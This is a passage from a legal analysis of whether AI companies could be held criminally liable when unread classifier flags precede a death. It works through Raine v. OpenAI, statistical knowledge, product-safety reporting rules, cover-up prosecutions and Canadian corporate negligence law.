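where *t* is the time or other cost of finding the fact, *r* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the chance of error. The error combines mistakes in searching, in generating an answer and in checking it. If each of these three steps goes wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, *e* is about 5.9 percent.

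With a reference time of one hour, a search that takes a minute and has that error rate scores about 0.93. An equally reliable search through paper archives that takes 160 hours scores about 0.006. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its available methods. A court would choose a threshold, and could set it higher when more is at stake.

Perrier then matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough procedure and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge if it could have run one but did not. In one of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker's monitoring software detects a failure rate of 0.1 percent, twice the permitted limit. Perrier concludes that the company actually knows of a possible defect and would be reckless to do nothing. Nobody in the example reads the result, so this proposal would treat some unread flags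 as knowledge.

That goes well beyond existing law, because recklessness requires consciously disregarding the risk. The formula also handles rare events badly. The classifier in the invented example is wrong about roughly 100,000 of a billion users, so its overall error rate is only 0.01 percent. If a court used that rate in the formula and the search was quick, the score would be almost perfect. The court would conclude that the company knew a flagged user was planning a killing, although more than 99.9 percent of flagged users were not.

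Perrier also wants companies to check that their software is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. This check might not catch the problem, because the suggested measure averages over all the software's predictions, and nearly a billion correct decisions not to flag anyone would far outnumber the bad flags. Even if the software reported 90 percent confidence in every flag, the average calibration error would be under 0.01 percent.

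One could fix this by counting errors only among the users the software flagged. The score would then fall below 0.001, which much better reflects how much the company learns from a flag alone.

Perrier tried the formula in a toy simulation, in which one firm searched 62 invented documents by keyword and another searched them with modern AI tools. Perrier designed the simulation to produce clear differences between the firms, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't test whether courts should use it. The measure seems most useful for negligence, where it matters how easily the company could have found out.

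### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, take a different approach, which focuses on how the AI system behaves. They compare AI to slaves under Roman law, who were not legal persons but whose business dealings could make their masters liable. They do not want to make AI a legal person. Instead, they would let courts use three features of a system as evidence:

- its pursuit of goals, as a proxy for intent
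- its ability to predict, as a proxy for foresight
- its safeguards, as a proxy for the standard of care

A court would then map how the developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use the map to divide the blame.

If no one read the flag, the software's score would be evidence that someone could have foreseen the harm, and the lack of any route from the score to a reviewer would be evidence of poor care. Both would help prove negligence. But recklessness requires a person to be aware of the risk, and a software prediction is not a person's awareness. The Constitution requires prosecutors to prove that mental state, and they would no longer have to if a jury could accept the prediction in its place.

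Mukherjee and Chang describe their proposal as a tool for finding the human choices behind the system, and it could help with that. Their map might lead investigators to the manager who decided that no one would review a certain kind of flag, but prosecutors would still have to prove what that manager was aware of. The proposal's five case studies concern a car collision, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing, and none is a homicide prosecution.

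### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents also allege that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations for signs of a growing crisis, and that its systems never ended a conversation with Adam.

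OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past warnings. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

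The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. By December 1 Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that product liability law does not cover services.

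A prosecutor looking at the same evidence would first need OpenAI's own logs. The parents allege that the company's systems tracked Adam in real time, but anyone can run a message through OpenAI's moderation tool later. Scores generated after his death would show what the software could detect, not what the company had recorded while he was alive.

Even if the logs confirm the scores, 377 flags may not prove much more than one, because flags on one person usually have the same cause. If the software wrongly flags someone once, it will probably do so again. In the invented example, someone planning a killing is 9,000 times as likely to set off the classifier as someone who is not, so one flag raises the chance that a user is planning a killing from one in 10 million to about one in 1,100. If flags were independent, a second would raise it to 89 percent and a third to over 99.99 percent. But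 a crime novelist could easily set off three flags by working on a single book.

Repeated flags still make it less likely that the flagging came from a stray joke or a song lyric. In Adam's case, the rise in flags over four months seems more informative than the total, because it suggests that something was changing. His parents also allege that the software recognized injuries in photographs he had uploaded. This adds more than another flagged message would, because it is a different kind of evidence. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than plans to kill others, so a flag for self-harm is much less likely to be a false alarm than a flag for murder. Even so, most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, so the flags would fall well short of establishing practical certainty that Adam would die.

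The parents, citing OpenAI's documentation, claim that its tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure measures how accurately the tool recognizes the subject, not whether it can predict a death.

They also allege that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0 percent for self-harm. In a civil case, this helps them argue that the system was badly designed, since it had months of context and apparently didn't use it. But it also makes it harder to treat unread scores as the company's beliefs. If a score of 90 percent meant that OpenAI knew Adam was in danger, a score of zero would mean that it thought he was safe on the night he died. It is more sensible to say that the software produced the scores and that, as far as the public record shows, nobody at the company believed anything about Adam.

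OpenAI's defense has a similar weakness. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, its software must have responded repeatedly to signs of danger, which makes it harder to argue that he hid them. But this too is evidence about the software. The allegations about the flags do not identify an employee who read one, whereas Marjorie Knoller herself received the warnings about her dogs.

The difference would matter in a criminal case. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, so a prosecutor would need to identify a person who had acted deliberately. Criminal negligence would be enough for involuntary manslaughter, and the flags would be much better evidence that a careful company would have looked than that anyone had acted deliberately.

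Even a human reader might not have contacted anyone outside OpenAI. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company's 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police automatically, out of respect for users' privacy, though the policy treated threats to other people differently.

### "Credible and imminent" is not the test for recklessness

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Al-Sibai). In its later statement, OpenAI required the risk to be "imminent and credible."

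Recklessness does not require the harm to be imminent. A PG&E engineer warned about the transmission line eleven years before it started the Camp Fire, and that delay did not make the risk insubstantial. A distant danger may be less likely to come about and may leave more time to deal with it. Both considerations bear on whether ignoring the danger was reckless, but neither automatically rules out recklessness.

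Suppose the company in the invented example adds this requirement, and 40 of the 572 users its reviewers still suspect seem about to act. Of those 40, 20 are planning a killing. The company refers all 40 to the police and takes no action against the other 532, of whom 52, or almost 10 percent, are also planning a killing. The company has followed its rule, but each of the 532 may still pose a risk that a jury would call substantial.

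"Credible" is harder to compare with the legal test because neither sets a numerical threshold. A reviewer might call a threat credible if the user could carry it out, or only if the user probably means it. A prosecutor would need the reviewers' training materials to find out which meaning they used.

Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justified. If the company chose its threshold for police referrals after studying how many innocent people a looser rule would expose to the police, it has evidence that it weighed the risk seriously. But it can't decide for itself what counts as reckless. The threshold also covers only referrals, so it doesn't explain why the company would keep serving a user it had decided not to report. A prosecutor would more likely base a charge on that continued service.

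A note that reads "credible but not imminent" may be worse for a company than it looks. It explains why nobody called the police, as OpenAI's threshold did in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it also records that someone at the company read the conversation and took the threat seriously. If the company then left the account open and the user killed someone, the prosecutor would have written evidence that someone there was aware of the risk, which is usually the hardest part of recklessness to prove.

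## What accumulated warnings prove, and the product liability precedents

A company that doubts every individual flag may still be almost sure that one of its users is dangerous. In the invented example of a classifier and its human reviewers, each user whom the reviewers still suspected had a 12.6 percent chance of planning a killing. If a company has 20 such users, the chance that at least one of them is planning a killing is 1 − 0.874²⁰, or about 93 percent. (This assumes that the cases are unrelated. If all 20 people were quoting the same video game, they might well all be harmless.)

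If only one planner in five carries out the plan, the chance that at least one of the 20 will kill someone is about 40 percent. But the reviewers in the example suspected 572 users, so the company should expect about 14 killings and could be practically certain of at least one, while still believing that each user was probably harmless.

### When deaths are certain but the victims are unknown

The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge does not require an identified victim. Someone who throws a grenade into a packed theater knowingly kills people without knowing who they are. A prosecutor could argue that the company with 572 suspects is in the same position.

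Kenneth Simons, a critic of the willful blindness doctrine, calls this kind of awareness statistical knowledge. In his 2012 article *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*, he considers a company that starts a large construction project expecting, from past experience, that some workers will die. He argues that going ahead with the project is usually much less culpable than committing a particular act knowing it will kill, and may not be culpable at all.

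Simons's conclusion seems right, because the certainty comes mostly from the size of the business. A firm that sells ten million cars can be sure that some will kill people, while a small rival selling equally dangerous cars cannot. If certainty were enough, the large firm would be guilty of knowing killing and the small one would not, even though both had taken the same care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests a similar limit in American tort law, treating a defendant who is sure of causing harm as intending it only if the harm will fall on a particular person or a small group in one place.

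The case of a company with a list of 572 suspects falls somewhere between the grenade and car factory examples. The company can review each account and close it, while a carmaker cannot examine and prevent each future accident. But the victims could be anyone, and each death depends on a separate decision by a person the company does not control. A court would probably not call this knowing killing, though there seems to be no decided case like it.

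Statistical knowledge is much better evidence of recklessness, which depends on whether the risk was justified. A builder who expects two deaths despite good precautions is not reckless, but one who expects five because he canceled the order for safety harnesses probably is. A prosecutor would want to add up the risk across all users, which seems fair if the charge concerns a decision that affected all of them, such as releasing a model.

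### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

OpenAI has a rough idea of how many of its users are in serious distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent," and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. If the rates have held since October 2025 while ChatGPT has gained users, the numbers are now higher.

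OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could alter the figures considerably. It also says it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

The figures show that OpenAI knew many very vulnerable people were talking to ChatGPT, but not that it knew ChatGPT would cause any of them to die. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

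A prosecutor would learn more from how often ChatGPT gave these users dangerous answers. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automated graders rated 91 percent of the new model's responses acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. It chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that its improvements had cut unsatisfactory responses in real conversations by 65 percent, but it gave no figure for how common they were before or after.

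That missing figure could matter a great deal. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people received a seriously harmful answer each week, that would be 1,200 people. An executive who knew this and had a fix ready would have trouble justifying a delay. The defense could answer that OpenAI's standard also counts responses that fall short in minor ways, and that the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

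OpenAI published these estimates six months after Adam Raine's death, so they do not establish what it knew while he was alive, though internal drafts might. The estimates also do not cover users planning violence against other people, so they would be of little use in the Florida State or Tumbler Ridge cases.

### What safety regulators treat a company as knowing

Regulators often require a company to act on complaints before it has concluded that its product is dangerous. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, explains in *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018) how it interprets the duty to report dangerous consumer products. A company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It should not wait until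 someone is injured or until it is certain, and it can deny in the report that anything is wrong with the product.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. It also treats the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true. The commission's *Imputed knowledge* shows that this approach was still in force in February 2026.

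The deadlines are short:

- Information should take no more than five days to get from the employee to the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting.
- An investigation should take no more than ten days, unless the company can show that it reasonably needed longer.
- The company must report within 24 hours of having reportable information.

Weekends and holidays don't count, so a company has a little over three weeks from the day a clerk opens the letter.

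The commission expects companies to study all the information they have, including production data, design changes, lawsuits, laboratory tests, complaints and product returns. It doesn't expressly say that they must study it together, but it would be hard to do the job properly otherwise. In the earlier example of the delivery vans, the company had an engineer's simulations and a clerk's six complaints, and nobody compared them. Vehicles have their own regulator, but by the commission's reasoning, the company would soon have counted as knowing about a possible defect, even though none of its employees had recognized one.

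This is constructive knowledge, and it is enough for a civil penalty because Congress defined "knowing" to include what a reasonable person would have known. A criminal conviction requires that the violation also be willful. (Until Congress changed the law in 2008, the government also had to notify the company of the violation first.) A homicide court could not use the commission's rules to find that a company was aware of a danger, but the rules are useful evidence of what a careful company does with scattered warnings, and so of negligence. They probably don't apply directly to chatbots, because the statute covers an "article" that a company makes or distributes for consumers, and an online service doesn't fit that word well.

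### Warnings that fall short of statistical proof

AI companies will often be able to say truthfully that a few terrible cases among hundreds of millions of users do not prove their product caused anything. Matrixx, the maker of a cold remedy, made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors had sued the company for failing to disclose reports that its nasal product Zicam, which allegedly brought in about 70 percent of its sales, had destroyed some customers' sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports did not matter unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance was unlikely to explain them.

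The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that doctors and drug regulators act on weaker evidence, so investors might reasonably want to know about that evidence too. Gathering enough data on a rare injury may be impossible, and running an experiment to confirm it may be unethical.

But the Court said that the "mere existence" of reports is not enough. The Food and Drug Administration entered nearly 500,000 of them into its system in 2009 alone, and someone who falls ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill without it. The significance of the reports depends on their "source, content, and context." According to the complaint, Matrixx had heard from three medical professionals and researchers about more than ten patients. One patient had felt a severe burning in his nose and immediately lost his sense of smell, and another had not had a cold that could explain the loss. A researcher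 had also sent a Matrixx vice president summaries of earlier studies linking zinc to the condition. The company had done no research of its own on the problem, yet it told the public that the allegations were "completely unfounded and misleading."

A thousand complaints from users that a chatbot upset them may prove less than reports from three psychiatrists who independently describe the same failure in long conversations and can explain why it happens.

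*Matrixx* is less useful to prosecutors for proving what the company believed. The Court found that the allegations, taken together, supported a strong inference that the company had kept quiet because it understood how investors would react. But the Court was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed the allegations were true. An executive can expect a report to hurt the share price without believing the report. That would be enough to make silence misleading in a securities case, but it would not prove that the executive recognized a danger to customers.

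### The Pinto evidence in a civil court

In the Indiana prosecution over the Ford Pinto, the jury never saw Ford's crash tests of earlier models. A California jury had seen such tests two years earlier in a civil case and awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

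The case concerned a six-month-old Pinto that stalled on a freeway in May 1972. Another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and it burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. Ford's tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. There was evidence that the tank would have been safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more space around the tank, which together would have cost $15.30 per car.

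The plaintiffs also traced the test results to particular people. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers approved the car knowing about the fuel tank. Copp's successor confirmed that the results had gone up the chain of command. A vice president chaired a meeting in April 1971 that discussed how much Ford would save by delaying the repairs. Two engineers had told Copp that they knew about the problem but were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that these two were not managers. The court replied that the engineers had either asked management for a change or known there was no point in asking, and that in both cases managers had made the decision.

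To award punitive damages in *Grimshaw*, the jury had to find malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding the probability of injury. That is close to recklessness. The court also required that someone with managerial authority be responsible, much as the Model Penal Code does for serious corporate crimes. *Grimshaw* is therefore a good guide to the evidence that a reckless homicide case against an AI company would need. The plaintiffs had tests that reproduced the failure, evidence that cheap repairs worked, and a record of who had decided to delay them.

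The Indiana jury might still have acquitted Ford if it had seen the same evidence. The California jurors only had to find that malice was more likely than not, and the appeals court viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs. The Indiana case also depended on how Ford had handled its recall. Still, excluding the tests hurt the prosecution, and a judge in a chatbot case could likewise exclude test results from an earlier version of the chatbot.

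### Charging the cover-up instead of the deaths

Prosecutors who have strong evidence that a company knew of a danger often charge it with hiding the danger rather than with killing anyone.

The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud. They deferred the prosecution in return for $900 million and an outside monitor, and they charged no employees.

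A Wisconsin state trooper worked out the connection between the GM switch and the airbags in a 2007 report on a fatal crash. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that the company had a copy in its files for years before the recall. Under the consumer product rules, a company with such a report would have counted as knowing about the defect almost at once. In the agreement, however, GM admitted that some of its personnel had known about the deadly defect from about the spring of 2012, and that it had not told the regulator until February 2014. Prosecutors therefore built the case on what GM's personnel had understood rather than on when the information reached the company.

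Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, a flight control system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about that system. They deferred the case in 2021 under a $2.5 billion settlement, and a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. The government later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement, but the two sides reached a new settlement, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request.

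The judge, Reed O'Connor, had also ruled in 2022 that the passengers' families had the rights of crime victims because the crashes were a foreseeable result of Boeing's deception. Deaths can therefore matter in a case even when the charge is deceiving a regulator. But the ruling concerned the families' rights in court and did not make Boeing guilty of homicide.

Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. In 2021 its companies agreed to pay $91 million in the first corporate prosecution for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of its American business, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, of failing to report the defect, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They had known about the fires for months before they told the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both men received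 prison sentences of more than three years, which shows that executives charged with concealing a danger, rather than with causing the harm, can still face substantial prison time.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which an AI system was driving. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging, though employees had already seen it on video. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That charge did not require the government to prove that anyone at Cruise had foreseen the injury.

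All four prosecutions were federal, and homicide is mostly a state crime, which partly explains the pattern. Concealment is also easier to prove. A false or missing report concerns something that has already happened, and usually a particular person wrote the false report or decided not to file one. The reporting law also creates a duty to act, which is hard to find when a chatbot company fails to call the police.

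The case of the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, tests both explanations. Its contaminated injections caused a 2012 meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. Federal prosecutors charged its co-owner, Barry Cadden, with murders as part of a racketeering case. In 2017 the jury convicted him of racketeering and fraud but did not find that he had committed the murders. Michigan then prosecuted him, and in 2024 he pleaded no contest to 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The murder allegations failed because of the evidence, but a state could still get convictions for the deaths by charging a crime that requires a lower mental state.

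No federal agency requires chatbot companies to report every dangerous defect, so they file fewer reports that could be falsified than carmakers do, but they must still answer an agency's questions truthfully. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. A knowingly false answer about internal test results could be a federal crime even if prosecutors could not connect those results to a death.

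### Is a chatbot a product?

A person injured by a defective product can often win damages without proving that the maker knew about the defect. Plaintiffs therefore want courts to treat chatbots as products, while companies prefer to call them services or publications.

The main decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on its chatbot app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

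Conway's distinction has a long history. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit decided the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia. The court held that the information in the book was not a product, but accepted that navigation charts for pilots might be, because people use them as tools. A chatbot's answer about a mushroom resembles the information in the encyclopedia, while the chatbot's memory, its age checks and the system that decides when to end a conversation seem more like parts of a machine.

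Judges in the social media cases had already disagreed about a similar question. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, rejected an all-or-nothing answer and asked whether each feature of the platforms resembled something that product liability law already covers. Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, decided that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. A court could therefore accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service without ending the lawsuits against the company.

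Whether an AI system counts as a product matters less in a criminal case. A manslaughter statute punishes causing a death, whether with a car, an electric line or careless advice. And because a product liability claim can succeed without proof of knowledge, a plaintiff's victory may not show what anyone at the company knew.

Classifying a chatbot as a product could still help a prosecutor who needs to show a duty to act. In many states, a manufacturer that discovers a serious danger after selling a product must take reasonable steps to warn customers. If a chatbot is a product, the company might owe that duty to its users, and a prosecutor could argue that knowingly staying silent was a criminal omission. This argument would fit the death of a user, as in the Raine case, much better than a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge, where a warning to users would not have protected the victims.

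### Internal research in the social media trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, negligent toward a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law.

The plaintiffs in both cases relied heavily on the companies' own research. In Los Angeles, jurors heard about Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little connection to whether teenagers could control their social media use, which undercut the argument that parents could solve the problem. In New Mexico, the state cited an internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on Meta's platforms. Like OpenAI's estimate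 of suicidal users, this was statistical knowledge, since it gave the number of victims without identifying any particular child.

That kind of knowledge can be enough for a consumer protection claim. New Mexico could compare what Meta told the public about safety with what its staff had estimated, without having to prove what had happened to any one child. But a homicide prosecutor would have to connect the research to a particular death. The research would be most useful if it described the same failure that contributed to the death, and if the person who decided to do nothing had read it.

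Research that a company stops can also be evidence of what it knew. In a related federal case, plaintiffs cited Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the project because it disliked the results. Meta says the study was flawed because participants' expectations influenced their answers. A criminal court would need to know what the people who ended the study believed. Ending a study they thought was worthless would be ordinary management, but a prosecutor could begin to argue willful blindness if they thought its findings were probably right.

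### From punitive damages to manslaughter in Florida

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best indication of how a Florida jury might judge an AI company's warnings. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a stop sign in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, who had been reaching for his phone, admitted he was at fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and added $200 million in punitive damages.

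In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads for which they were not designed. Tesla still allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to rely on a large number of crash reports. One expert warning that identified the danger and proposed a practical remedy probably helped their case more than hundreds of vague complaints would have.

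This matters in criminal law because the Florida Supreme Court wrote in *White Construction Co. v. Dupont* (1984) that negligence must be as serious to justify punitive damages as to support a manslaughter conviction. The court threw out the punitive damages in that case even though the company knew that the loader that injured a worker had defective brakes.

Florida's legislature has since set its own standard for punitive damages, which requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It describes gross negligence as "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. A jury can therefore award punitive damages against a company that was merely indifferent, though indifference might not be enough for a crime that requires awareness. But manslaughter in Florida does not strictly require awareness either, so the two standards remain fairly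 close.

Prosecutors considering a manslaughter charge against OpenAI could learn from the proof that persuaded the jury in *Benavides*. They would look for a warning, from inside or outside the company, that ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks in a particular way, a safeguard that would have stopped it, and a manager who rejected that safeguard. They would have to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. The Tesla jury could also assign two-thirds of the blame to the driver, whereas a criminal jury would have to find the company guilty or not guilty.

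## Laws in Canada, Britain and Australia that find fault in the organization

An American federal court can convict a company because of what one junior employee did. English judges adopted a much narrower rule, the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if one of the people who direct it has one. Canada and Australia inherited this rule, but they and Britain have since passed laws to get around it. Some of these laws let a court find fault in how a company was run, even if no single employee is guilty.

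### Tesco's washing powder

The leading case on the doctrine is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store put up a poster for a special offer on washing powder and then ran out of the marked low-price packets, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*. An assistant filled the shelf with ordinary packets, the store manager didn't notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco had a defense if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the mistake was the fault of "another person." The judges therefore had to decide whether the store manager counted as Tesco or as another person.

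The judges decided that the store manager was legally a different person from Tesco. Tesco had hundreds of stores, and the directors had not given him their power to run the company. Lord Reid reasoned that a director acts *as* the company, whereas a store manager only works for it. Courts use the same reasoning when a crime requires a guilty mind. According to a 2011 Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives, the jury must usually decide whether the guilty people were the company's "directing mind and will."

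Within weeks, a member of Parliament complained that nobody had expected a large concern "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971).

In the manslaughter cases that followed, small companies were easier to convict than large ones. In 1993 four teenagers drowned on a canoe trip run by OLL, a small activity company. Two former instructors had warned its managing director in writing that somebody could die. His guilt counted as the company's because he directed it, and in 1994 OLL became the first company in England convicted of manslaughter. The ferry operator whose ship capsized with its bow doors open was acquitted because nobody senior enough was personally guilty. After a 1997 train crash killed seven people in west London, the Court of Appeal confirmed that prosecutors needed a guilty individual even when the charge was gross negligence. Directors of a large company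 could therefore protect it from conviction by having little to do with safety.

### How Canada combines employees' conduct

In 1992 an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners. Prosecutors charged two managers but mishandled the case, as York University's *The Criminal Code and Industrial Accidents* (2013) recounts. Parliament responded in 2003 with separate rules for crimes of negligence and for crimes that require a more culpable mental state.

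Section 22.1, the rule for negligence, appears in Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985). A court applies it in three steps.

1. It looks at what the company's representatives did within the scope of their authority. (Representatives include directors, employees, agents and contractors.) Either one of them committed the offense, or two or more did things that would have been an offense if one person had done them all.
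2. It identifies the senior officer responsible for that part of the company's activities.
3. It asks whether that officer departed "markedly" from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offense. If several senior officers were responsible, the court can judge them collectively.

Justice Canada's *A Plain Language Guide* gives the example of a factory with three safety systems. Three employees each switch one off, thinking that the other two are still running, and an accident kills someone. None of the employees is likely to be guilty, but through them the company has switched off all three systems. The court then asks whether the person in charge of safety should have had a way to stop employees from switching off the systems independently, and how far short of similar organizations' practice the company fell by not having one.

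This differs from American collective knowledge because the court combines what people did, so it doesn't have to assume that anyone knew all three systems were off. In the earlier delivery van example, it was unclear whether an American court could add up the minor lapses of the engineer, the clerk and the head of product. A Canadian court clearly could, though it would still have to find that a senior officer's care was markedly poor.

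### Metron and the meaning of "senior officer"

On December 24, 2009, a hanging work platform collapsed outside the fourteenth floor of a Toronto apartment building, killing four people working for Metron Construction. According to Aird & Berlis' *Occupational Health and Safety Law* (2013), six people were on the platform, though the usual practice was two, and there were only two lifelines. The platform also had no identifying seals and did not match its design drawings.

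Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death. The trial judge fined the company $200,000, which the Ontario Court of Appeal raised to $750,000 in *R. v. Metron Construction Corp* (2013). The court held that the low rank of the person at fault did not make the company less culpable.

York University describes section 22.1 as creating liability even when nobody can identify the responsible decision makers. Parliament may have intended this, but *Metron* did not test whether a court can combine several people's conduct into one offense. According to Mondaq (2012), the company's guilt under the agreed facts rested entirely on the site supervisor, who had died in the fall.

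*Metron* shows how far down a company the term "senior officer" can reach. The definition covers anyone with an important role in setting policy or in managing an important part of the company's activities. The supervisor qualified because he managed the project. A Quebec court later found CFG Construction guilty because its head mechanic had an important role and had fallen short of reasonable care, as Lavery explains. The head of a chatbot company's review team might well qualify too.

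Section 22.2 covers crimes that require recklessness, knowledge or intent, and prosecutors must show that one senior officer had the whole mental state rather than combine it from several people. Under the text published by Justice Canada, a senior officer who means at least partly to benefit the company must commit the offense, direct others to commit it, or know that a representative is committing it and fail to take all reasonable steps to stop them. In the first ruling on the section, a Quebec court held that "senior officer" covers more people than the older "directing mind" test did, according to Mondaq's *First decision on the impact of the new section 22.2*.

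A Canadian federal bill that died in January 2025 would have made it an offense to make an AI system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if the system then caused such harm. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* argues that the offense would have narrowed the gap in the law. Prosecutors would not have had to argue about a duty to act, but because the offense required at least recklessness, they would still have had to show under section 22.2 that one senior officer saw the danger.

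### Applying section 22.1 to Tumbler Ridge

The police investigation of the shooting was still "active and ongoing" in July 2026 (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*). Canadian prosecutors have not announced a case against OpenAI. If they considered one, criminal negligence causing death would be the natural charge, because they would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack.

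They would also depend less on establishing who decided against calling the police. Under section 22.1, the important questions are who was responsible for police referrals in June 2025 and whether that person had set up a reasonable way of making them. As chief executive, Altman is automatically a senior officer, but prosecutors would still have to connect him to this part of the business.

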